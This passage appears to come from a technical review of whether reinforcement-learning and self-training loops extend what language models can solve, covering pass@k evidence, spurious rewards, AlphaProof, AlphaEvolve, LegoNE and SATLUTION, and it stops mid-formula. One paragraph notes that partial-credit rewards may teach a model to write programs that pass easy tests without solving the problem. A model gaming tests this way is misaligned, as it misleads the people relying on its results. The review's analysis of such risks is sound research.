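Most of the improvement on problems outside the training set came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. After that, the model mainly got better at the problems it was training on, and pass@256 fell. Overfitting may explain much of that drop, since 450 steps at 128 problems per step amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Such drops are common but not inevitable. On the easier MATH500 test, all six reinforcement learning algorithms raised pass@256 slightly, from the base model's 96.2% to between 96.4% and 97.4%, while pass@1 more than doubled.

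One possible cause is that training makes a model's outputs less random, so 256 attempts contain fewer different ideas. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This improved its results slightly, but the base model still did better when both models had many attempts.

The pass@k test can detect when a model has become able to solve a wider range of problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every value of k tested.

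Models that supply their own rewards in the loop seem to lose the ability to solve even more problems. Gupta and Joshi report that three models trained this way lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

### Reports of wider reach

*ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, reports the opposite result. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) calls it the clearest evidence that a loop can go beyond its base model. The ProRL researchers trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks. They penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which they reset during training. By Strozzi's account, pass@k rose at every budget. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had never solved, including graph-colouring problems of a size it had not trained on. Varied tasks would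 reduce the overfitting that Yue and colleagues' single run probably suffered from, so both results may be correct for the kind of training each study used.

In 2026, the best evidence that loops can teach models to solve new problems came from loops that added something to ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts each at every training problem, to find which problems each model could barely solve and which it couldn't. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions for 20 problems near that boundary, and the student learned to imitate them before training with GRPO. They ran this process for three rounds. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary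 reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

The second figure supports Yue and colleagues, since the same kind of training failed to extend reach when the model had only its own attempts to learn from. The first shows that a very small outside contribution can change this. However, the teacher's solutions may not have contained new mathematics. The researchers asked for explicit self-reflection and several approaches to each problem, so the students may have learned a more exploratory way of working that helped them use what they already knew.

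Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, added a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. Some questions require searches that depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director.

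| Type of question (100 of each) | Solved by base model | Solved after training | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives agents new capabilities on questions of the last type. The mathematics row shows how much these counts can move by chance, since the training included no mathematics and six problems still changed sides. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. For the two search rows combined, which split ten to two, the figure is 4%. A real gain is therefore likely, but it is small. The researchers also found that training had shifted weight among strategies the base model already used, especially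 in how it combined the information it had retrieved. Such a shift can make a rare success common enough to appear within 64 attempts without creating a new method.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) shows how far reinforcement learning can raise first-attempt accuracy. Its largest model, with a trillion parameters, began reinforcement learning without imitating any worked solutions. After the first stage of training, it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, while a 104-billion-parameter model at the same stage scored 65.3%. The researchers argue that a model's knowledge from pre-training limits what it can find by exploring, which would help explain the difference. Because these are pass@1 scores, they cannot show whether either model learned new methods or came to use existing ones more reliably.

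### A loop with an exact checker and no teacher

Strozzi designed a loop to separate the two explanations. The problems come from a small programming language for transforming text, similar to the FlashFill feature in spreadsheets. A generator picks a random program and runs it on invented names, dates, email addresses and codes. The solver is given two of the resulting input-output pairs and has to write a program that also gives the right output on hidden pairs. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" becomes "Ada" and "Tim Hunt" becomes "Tim", the program could be taking the first word or the first three letters. A hidden pair with the input "Alan Turing" distinguishes the two, because the first program returns "Alan" and the second returns "Ala".

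An interpreter for the language runs each program and compares the outputs exactly, so the filter makes no mistakes about the pairs it checks. The problems are also specific enough that when Strozzi tried random alternative programs on the visible pairs, only 5 in 1,000 fitted.

The solver was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Its first version had already trained on programs with up to three parts. In each round of self-training, the current version attempted fresh problems, and the next version trained only on the programs that passed the interpreter's check. No larger model was used, and the solver never trained on the generator's hidden programs. The outside signal came from the interpreter and the generated examples, both of which follow from the rules of the language, as Python's results do in Absolute Zero.

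Strozzi measured how many of 200 easy and 200 hard problems the solver could solve in eight attempts. The hard set included programs with four parts, one more than the solver had trained on. The average gains over four independent training runs, in percentage points, were:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| First round of self-training | +7.2 | +5.1 |
| Second round | +1.9 | +2.8 |

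Strozzi takes the slowdown as a sign that the loop was using up what the model could already reach. This is weak evidence, because gains also shrink when a model learns new skills in order of difficulty, and there were only two rounds. The slowdown also wasn't uniform, since the number of hard problems solved in the original run rose steadily from 76 to 84 to 92.

The comparison at 64 attempts is more informative. The table gives the results of that run:

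| | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Self-training improved results at eight attempts per problem but worsened them at 64. In all four runs, the first version of the model solved more problems in 64 attempts than the final version did, by 6 to 13 problems on the easy set and 7 to 15 on the hard set. On the easy set, going from 8 to 64 attempts added 22 points to the first version's score but only 8.5 to the final version's. The final version's extra attempts mostly repeated ideas it had already tried.

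The number of different correct programs per solved problem rose from 2.79 to 4.05 between rounds, so the training text did not become less varied. A developer who tracked only the variety of accepted outputs would have missed the decline in the range of problems the model could solve.

The experiment rules out both a hidden teacher and an inaccurate filter as explanations, which few other experiments do. It covers one 4-billion-parameter model, one language and two rounds of imitation, so it provides little evidence about what thousands of steps of reinforcement learning can achieve. Strozzi also points out that the loop did nothing to encourage exploration, since it trained only on programs the solver had already found. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, and each run's 64-attempt figures come from a single split of the examples.

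### Zeros that are not zero

Several of these results depend on problems that the base model "never" solved. A problem that it solves once in 1,000 attempts will usually look like one of them:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|
| 64 | 94% |
| 256 | 77% |
| 1,024 | 36% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Suppose training raises the success rate on each of 100 problems from 0.1% to 5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model will fail to solve about 94 of them, and the trained model will solve about 96. About 90 problems will seem newly learned, although the base model could already solve each one about once in 1,000 attempts. Making too few attempts can also make an ability seem lost when it has only become rare.

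Strozzi encountered this in practice. Some types of program had no successes when the test set contained only three to five examples of them. With more examples, the solver solved 5% to 38% of the problems of those types. Strozzi therefore argues that claims like ProRL's, which rest on problems with no observed success, need larger samples. Researchers could give the base model several thousand more attempts at each problem that seems newly solvable. If it still failed, they would have a useful upper limit on its success rate, though not proof that the rate is zero.

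A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether it ever produces a correct solution depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. But sampling software often cuts off the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some texts impossible. Yue and colleagues themselves sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%.

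### Why unsampled answers earn nothing, and how reach can still grow

A filter acts only on the outputs it receives, so the loop stalls on any problem that the model always fails. Rad and colleagues use the term "support barrier" for the extreme case, in which the model initially assigns zero probability to any correct answer.

Their equation for the error rate on a single problem also shows how slowly rare answers grow. With a perfect verifier, the time a model needs to reach a 50% success rate on a problem is proportional to

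$$\frac{2p_0-1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

where $p_0$ is its initial error rate. A problem that starts at 0.1% success takes 7.6 times as long as one that starts at 5%, and a problem that starts at one in a million takes 242 times as long. Real training is harsher than this average. If the model makes eight attempts at the 0.1% problem each time it comes up, all eight fail on 99.2% of occasions, and the model learns nothing from them.

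Rad and colleagues also find that when a problem has several correct solutions, the one that was most common at the start of training eventually displaces the others. This could help explain the loss of reach. A model uses the same weights for all problems, so if training suppresses a method that is rarely the best choice, the model may stop solving the few problems that need it.

Shared weights can also work in the loop's favour. The equation treats each problem on its own, but practice on one problem can make a step in another more likely. Imagine a problem that takes ten separate steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. It will solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, which no experiment could detect. Now suppose that easier problems each practise one or two of the steps:

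| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 35% |

Once the model gets each step right half the time, it occasionally produces complete solutions, which the loop can reward directly. The model could sometimes perform each step from the start, but by any practical test it has acquired a new ability. This process takes many rounds because the later problems become useful only after the model has trained on the earlier ones. It fails if the model can never perform one of the steps.

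Partial credit can serve the same purpose. Suppose one of eight programs passes 3 of a problem's 10 tests and the others pass none. An all-or-nothing reward gives every program an advantage of zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO's normalisation gives the best program an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass every test. However, the model may learn to write programs that pass the easy tests but cannot be extended to pass the rest. Cai, Fang and colleagues mention another approach from earlier work, which starts the model near the end of a known solution and then moves the starting point back, but this requires someone to supply the solution.

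AlphaZero improved from random play to superhuman chess through many small steps of this kind. Language models have not repeated this as clearly. Yue and colleagues suggest this is because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, so a model has to rely on its pre-training to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from familiar patterns are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, which keeps training close to what the base model already does.

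### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise without the model learning from the filter's verdicts. In the best-known case, Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

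Random verdicts have a Youden's J of zero, so accuracy should on average stay level. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain under random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the limit stops a token's probability from moving more than 20% from its previous value. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never cuts off an increase. The lower limit is 0.72, so clipping can cut off a decrease. Random rewards can therefore make choices that were already very common even more so. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such choice was to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to improve its accuracy.

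*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random or wrong rewards to leaked test data. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems that the model could not have seen, correct rewards gave steady improvement, random or wrong rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards quickly caused a collapse. With correct rewards, the Qwen model did better than its best of 16 attempts before training. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the ability is new, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

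Later work suggests that neither explanation is complete. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found the bias from clipping was too small to teach anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Its researchers believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's.

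*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the prompt. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Putting an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens sharply changed the results, as it did for a Qwen and a Llama model. A prompt can thus draw out useful behaviour that random updates then happen to strengthen. These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably differs between models. None of them needs the reward to carry information about the answers, so the gains in such runs come from more frequent use of behaviour the model already had.

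Leaked data also affects the pass@k debate. A base model that has memorised an answer may produce it once in several hundred attempts, and researchers will count the problem as one the model could already solve. Leaks of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME may therefore have made the Qwen base models seem able to solve more problems than they could without memorised answers. Leaks are unlikely to explain all the crossings, because Yue and colleagues also found crossings with LLaMA and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025.

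A teacher model's contribution can also be hard to spot. One of the models that Cai, Fang and colleagues started from had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so reinforcement learning could bring out methods it had picked up from them. Comparing such a model before and after reinforcement learning is fair, but comparing it with the original pre-trained model would attribute the teacher's contribution to the loop. *Ring-Zero* describes its first stage as free of human-annotated data, yet the reward still depends on comparing every final answer with a reference answer.

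### Luck or ability

A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may have guessed the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, the number of problems solved is weak evidence of ability unless someone checks the reasoning.

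Yue and colleagues did so for the problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, leaving 18 of 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of the rare successes were therefore real, although the AIME samples are very small.

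Programs are harder to get right by chance. In Strozzi's language, 64 random programs would have a 27% chance of including one that fits the two visible pairs, but a correct program must also fit all the hidden pairs. In 64 attempts, the first version of the solver found a program that fitted the visible pairs for 79% of the easy problems, but one that also fitted the hidden pairs for only 68%.

A success reflects ability if the method behind it would also work on a slightly different problem. Researchers can test this by changing the numbers in the problem and sampling again. A model that guessed will do no better than chance on the new version, one that had memorised the answer will tend to repeat the old number, and one with a sound method that it rarely uses will succeed about as often as before. The success rate alone can't show whether a model has an ability, because a model can get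 a fifth of multiple-choice questions right by guessing, while even one valid proof in 1,000 attempts reflects ability.

How useful an ability is depends on how often the model succeeds. With an exact checker, someone can run 1,000 attempts and keep the one that works, so the base model's ability to solve more problems is useful, though it takes more compute. Without a checker, that person can't tell which of the 1,000 answers is right, and will get more from a trained model that solves fewer problems but solves them on the first attempt.

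## What supplies the new information when a loop does research?

Someone with an exact checker can also run thousands of attempts at an unanswered question. There is no answer key to learn from, so in mathematics the new information usually comes from computation on definitions that people have written down. In experimental work, some of it comes from a measurement whose outcome was in neither the model nor the rule for judging its attempts.

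### Proofs that a machine can check

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program called the kernel checks every step. The test problems came from competitions, so the people who set them knew the solutions, but AlphaProof had no access to those solutions. The paper gives an unusually full account of what went into the loop.

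People supplied a great deal of the information. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Its problems came from roughly a million questions in ordinary language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand to train a translator model, which turned the million questions into about 80 million formal statements.

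The final version of the translator translated only 60% of a sample of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems correctly at the first attempt. Its mistakes did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem still gave AlphaProof a statement to prove or disprove. Lean checks a proof against the statement as written, so a bad translation changes what the system practises but does not make the verdict wrong. In the competition itself, a proof of the wrong statement would have been worthless, so experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand.

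The model suggested the next step and estimated how many steps remained, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's tried the suggestions. Training used only the attempts that Lean accepted as proofs or disproofs, and a tenth of each batch still came from the human-written proofs. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took another 100,000.

For a hard problem, AlphaProof could also train on variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A Gemini model wrote most of these, following a curated set of 791 examples, and each target problem ended up with hundreds of thousands of variants. The easier variants give the system something to learn from even if it always fails on the target. The share of problems solved was as follows:

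| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems (without geometry) | Putnam problems (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second, so the 15 to 17 points between them are not all due to the variants. Search alone added 10 to 12 points when its computation rose 360-fold. If it had kept gaining at that rate, another 1,000-fold increase would have added 12 to 14 points. Its gains might have slowed instead, but without a comparison at equal computation, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the variants.

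AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, after two to three days of training on variants of each. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. A quick search by AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. Most of Gemini's guesses were wrong, but the checker made them useful by letting AlphaProof rule many of them out.

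Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof solved about 73% of past IMO problems in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. The translator correctly translated 81% of algebra problems and 33% of combinatorics problems. Poorly translated practice problems may have held the prover back, although combinatorics could also be harder both to state formally and to prove.

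### Programs that search for constructions

Competition problems have known solutions and need only known concepts, but AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, works on open problems (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that scores any program. Gemini models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose changes, the evaluator scores the new versions, and a database stores them for later prompts.

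AlphaEvolve does not retrain Gemini, so it isn't strictly a self-improvement loop. Its results accumulate in the database and reach the model through the prompt. The data processing inequality still applies, but to the model and database together rather than to the model alone.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. It needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers and also works for complex numbers. The school method needs 64, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49.

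A program that Gemini had improved found the 48-multiplication method by computation; no model wrote the method down directly. People supplied the original version, a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers. Over 15 rounds of changes, Gemini rewrote parts of it, for instance by adding random noise and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half numbers. The researchers had also asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt, and the evaluator rounded the results so that it could check them exactly.

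Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One problem is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, all touching it without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Finding such an arrangement is hard, but a program can check it by measuring the distances between all 175,528 pairs of spheres.

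Li and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among the successes of open loops, but their criterion doesn't fit the sphere problem well. The distances follow from the proposed arrangement and the definition of the problem. If the model already has that definition, the evaluator adds no Shannon information ($I(X;S\mid D) = 0$). The arrangement is new only in the weaker sense that applied to AlphaZero's chess, that nobody had done the computation that finds it.

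People contribute more than is apparent from the two files that a user supplies. The mathematicians Javier Gomez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later paper on AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, also says that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the system, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. An evaluator that looks simple in the finished work may therefore incorporate what people learned from many failed runs.

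In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) rank loops by how much people must keep supplying while training runs. They point out that this ranking does not measure how much human knowledge went into building the loop. AlphaEvolve, for example, can run for a long time without help on a problem that took experts months to set up.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that other developers can get similar results with a different search system. However, CodeEvolve had the advantage of starting from problems that someone had already put into a suitable form, with a published score to beat.

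### A filter that proves a guarantee

Checking one arrangement of spheres is easier than checking that an algorithm works for every possible input. LegoNE does the second kind of check for algorithms in game theory. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) explains how LegoNE works and uses it as the starting point for a new result.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Exact equilibria are hard to compute, so researchers look for fast algorithms that find approximate ones. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, an error of 0.5 means that neither player could gain more than 0.5 by switching.

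A simple algorithm achieves this error for two players. It picks any strategy A for the first player, finds the second player's best reply B, and then finds the first player's best reply C to B. The first player uses A and C half the time each, while the second always uses B. The first player loses nothing when using C and at most 1 when using A, so at most 0.5 on average. The second player loses nothing against A, because B is the best reply to it, and at most 1 against C, so also at most 0.5 on average.

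LegoNE treats operations such as "find the best reply" and "mix two strategies" as building blocks with known properties. A language model can propose a new combination of blocks, and an analyser then turns their properties into an optimisation problem of fixed size. An upper bound on the solution to that problem is also an upper bound on the algorithm's error in any game. This bound can be higher than the algorithm's true worst-case error, because the constraints may allow combinations of values that no real game produces. For three-player games, LegoNE lowered the best guaranteed error from 0.6 to 0.5.

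For two players, the best guarantee stayed at 0.3393 for 15 years before other researchers lowered it to 1/3. Li and Li's October 2026 preprint reports a guarantee of about 0.3095. All these guarantees except the 0.5 for two players allow an extra error that the user can make as small as desired. OpenAI's programming agent Codex proposed and refined the algorithms, worked out the properties of the blocks and developed the proof. Li and Li supplied the LegoNE approach, and Codex combined an optimisation method from earlier research with two ways of mixing strategies that came from their group's work.

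A message from outside also prompted the work. Davit Gondauri emailed them about a preprint that reported improving on 1/3 by only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so they looked for a substantially different method. They have published programs that check the proof exactly, but other specialists have had little time to examine the result.

### What machine checking leaves open

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other AI systems, Aristotle and AxiomProver, have each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which means that they wrote machine-checked versions of the solutions in Lean. We can't tell from this alone who found the arguments, since a system can also translate a proof that a person or another model wrote.

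If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original question and search the literature for an earlier solution. A proof in ordinary language needs both checks, and a mathematician also has to verify the argument.

People often remain involved in the formal work too. The same paper describes a project in which an AI agent and two human experts formalised a known result, the Brascamp-Lieb theorem. In another, a mathematician guided the system for ten days to formalise a result in mathematical physics. Such proofs are as reliable as fully automatic ones, but they are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

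### Improving a program without retraining the model

Mathematical evaluators mostly calculate consequences of definitions. SATLUTION also measures how fast programs run. It improves SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. For example, "A or B, and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking hardware designs.

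In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) started with five solvers and 400 test formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition. One Claude model planned changes and another edited the code, which was tens of thousands of lines long. Every version had to pass correctness checks, including checks of its proofs that some formulas have no solution. The researchers then used a cluster of 800 computer nodes to measure how quickly each version that passed solved the formulas.

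The loop ran for 70 cycles. The checks caught 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that gave invalid results and nine that were much slower. By about the 50th cycle, the best version was faster on the 2024 formulas than the solver that won the 2025 competition.

A fairer test used the 2025 competition's formulas, which the loop had not used. The three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, compared with 334 and 331 for that year's top two entrants. The researchers ran these tests themselves, and the winner solved only 327 in the official results, so the totals depend on the hardware. A lead of 13 on new formulas is still good evidence that the changes were useful beyond the 2024 set.

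The loop's improvements are in the solver's code, and its lessons are in rule files that the agents updated, including lists of past mistakes to avoid. The Claude models' weights did not change, so without these files the original models would not have the loop's findings. Another model could use the files immediately. People wrote the first set of rules, and agents that started without those rules, or relied only on rules they had written themselves, consistently did worse.

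### When the result is a measurement

When a loop follows a rule such as "keep the faster solver," timing the solvers supplies the information about which one is faster, and the rule only determines which one to keep. In an experiment, the source of new information can therefore be separate from both the model and the filter.

Two of AlphaEvolve's engineering tasks are clear examples. In the first, the system searched for better ways to divide up a matrix calculation that Google uses to train Gemini, and measured each version's running time on real TPUs. It tuned the method on half of the matrix sizes that users needed and kept the other half for testing. The result ran 23% faster on average than the method experts had designed.

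In the second, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A simulator scored each version using records of past workloads, and the researchers tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the scoring. Google then put it into use, and measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused.

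| Task | What determines the score | Could unlimited computation replace the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a statement in Lean | The statement and the rules of logic | Yes |
| Arranging spheres | The definition of the problem | Yes |
| Making a solver or a matrix calculation faster | The program and the hardware | Only with a complete description of the hardware |
| Assigning jobs in a data centre | The jobs that users submit | No |

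The data-centre records are new information in Shannon's sense, because reasoning alone could not reveal which jobs people had submitted. A simulator makes these records easy to reuse, but running it again on the same records adds no new workloads. Only new records can show whether users' habits have changed. The measurements after deployment also tested whether the simulator was accurate enough, which the simulator could not test itself.

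Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments because AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring. We can therefore infer little from their results about research that involves growing cells or interviewing people.

### Slow and expensive experiments

However fast its computers are, a loop must wait for an experiment to finish before it can observe the result. If an experiment only shows whether an idea works, it supplies at most 1 bit. When one idea in 100 works, the average is at most 0.081 bits per experiment. A model whose ideas worked one time in ten would raise this limit to 0.47 bits.

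A model whose ideas worked one time in ten instead of one in 100 would raise that limit almost sixfold and produce ten times as many successes. Computation is therefore useful even where it cannot supply the observation itself. A model can eliminate ideas that contradict known results, or use a simulator to pick the most promising ones before anyone runs a test.

Detailed measurements can supply more than a yes or a no, but noise limits them. Suppose the true effects of different ideas vary with variance $\sigma_s^2$, the measurement errors are independent with variance $\sigma_n^2$, and both follow a normal distribution. The average of $n$ measurements of one idea then carries

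$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{n\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)\text{ bits}$$

about its effect. If the two variances are equal, one measurement carries 0.5 bits, four carry 1.16 and 16 carry 2.04. Sixteen times the cost thus buys about four times the information. Measuring 16 different ideas once each would supply 8 bits in total, although it would leave more doubt about any one of them.

Waiting time is a separate limit. The SAT Competition allows 5,000 seconds per formula, so testing a solver under its rules can take 83 minutes even if every formula has its own computer. Seventy such tests in a row would take up to four days, while 70 six-month crop trials in a row would take 35 years. Researchers could collect more observations per year by running crop trials side by side, but they could not use the results of one trial to design another in the same season.

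A faster model does not help much when testing takes up most of the cycle. If each cycle takes one day to plan and nine days to test, a model that planned instantly would shorten it only from ten days to nine. To save more time, researchers would have to make the experiments faster, learn more from each one, or run fewer of them.

AlphaEvolve illustrates the difference between speeding up one step and speeding up the whole process. It reduced the engineering work on the matrix calculation from several months to days, but the improvement shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training. The feedback is real, but a 1% saving makes it weak.

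Whether such feedback can sustain itself depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement makes all later research 1% faster but takes 2% more work than the one before. Each round then takes about 1% longer than the last, and the time per round doubles after 70 rounds. If the two percentages were swapped, it would halve over the same number of rounds. A developer would need to measure both rates over many rounds to know which case applies.

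SATLUTION provides some evidence on one of them. Its solvers improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles and more slowly after that, so further gains did become harder to find. But the loop kept using the same 400 formulas, and a faster SAT solver does not make a language model better at writing solvers. We therefore can't infer from the slowdown what would happen in a loop that improved its own research tools.

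## When loop designs are compared, does the filter or the source set the limit?

SATLUTION's gains shrank while the loop kept using the same 400 formulas. A loop may slow or stop improving because the model no longer writes anything better, or because the filter fails to pick the model's better outputs. To tell which, we can sample several answers to each problem, let the filter choose one, and then check whether each answer is correct.

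### Counting the two kinds of failure

On some problems the filter chooses a correct answer. On others it chooses a wrong answer although a correct one is available, and on the rest no candidate is correct. As shares of all the problems, these add up to the whole:

$$100\% = \text{accuracy of the chosen answer} + \text{selection loss} + \text{coverage loss}$$

A perfect filter would remove the selection loss but leave the coverage loss unchanged. A developer needs more or better candidates to reduce the coverage loss.

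Feng and colleagues published figures that allow this calculation for their transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix. They used beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers side by side and ends with a fixed number of complete candidates. The model's own choice is the candidate with the highest probability. The table counts an answer as correct if it is within 1% of the true values. Feng and colleagues report the accuracies, and the two losses follow by subtraction:

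| Candidates | Chosen answer correct | Selection loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 0 | 79.8% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 23.6% | 56.9% |
| 25 | 19.3% | 33.9% | 46.8% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 41.2% | 39.6% |

With 50 candidates, at least one is correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but selecting by the model's probabilities gives a correct answer for only 19.2%. The source (no correct candidate) and the filter (a correct candidate not selected) then account for about equal losses. With 10 candidates, the source's loss is more than twice the filter's, although the model and selection method are the same. Whether the filter is the bottleneck therefore depends on the number of candidates.

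The answer also depends on how accurate a response must be to count as correct. With 50 candidates and a tolerance of 2%, the selection loss is 24.5 points and the coverage loss is 9.6, which suggests a filter problem. Tightening the tolerance to 0.5% for the same candidates lowers the selection loss to 20.5 points but raises the coverage loss to 77.1, which suggests a source problem.

Lucky guesses also count as correct candidates, so a large enough sample can make a source problem look like a filter problem. A developer should calculate the split using the number of candidates the loop will actually draw.

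### When most problems have no correct candidate

The balance is different in Strozzi's language for transforming text. An interpreter checks every program exactly on the two visible input-output pairs, but the loop cannot use the hidden pairs to choose between programs that pass. With eight samples per easy problem, a simple choice among the passing programs was correct for 34.1% of the problems, averaged over six ways of splitting the examples. The samples included a correct program for 46.7%. By the same subtraction, the selection loss is 12.6 points and the coverage loss is 53.3 points, more than four times as large.

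Strozzi also trained a critic to predict whether a program that fits the visible pairs will fit the hidden ones. The critic learned from the solver's own programs, labelled by the interpreter, so it brought in outside information as well as better judgement. It raised accuracy by 9.1 points on average, which is most of the 12.6 points, although the two figures come from separate sets of samples. In one run where both methods used the same samples, the simple choice scored 33.5% and the critic 42.5%, out of a possible 44.0%. A perfect critic could add only another 1.5 points, and any further gain would have to come from the source, for example through more samples.

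In that run, the critic's whole gain came from 45 of the 200 problems, on which some of the passing programs fitted the hidden pairs and others did not. The critic chose correctly on 42 of these and the simple method on 24. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, give a formula for this dependence when there are two candidates. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is adequate. Let $J_{\text{mix}}(h)$ be twice the probability that the selector $h$ picks the adequate one in such a pair, minus 1. Replacing $h$ with another selector $h'$ changes the share of adequate answers by

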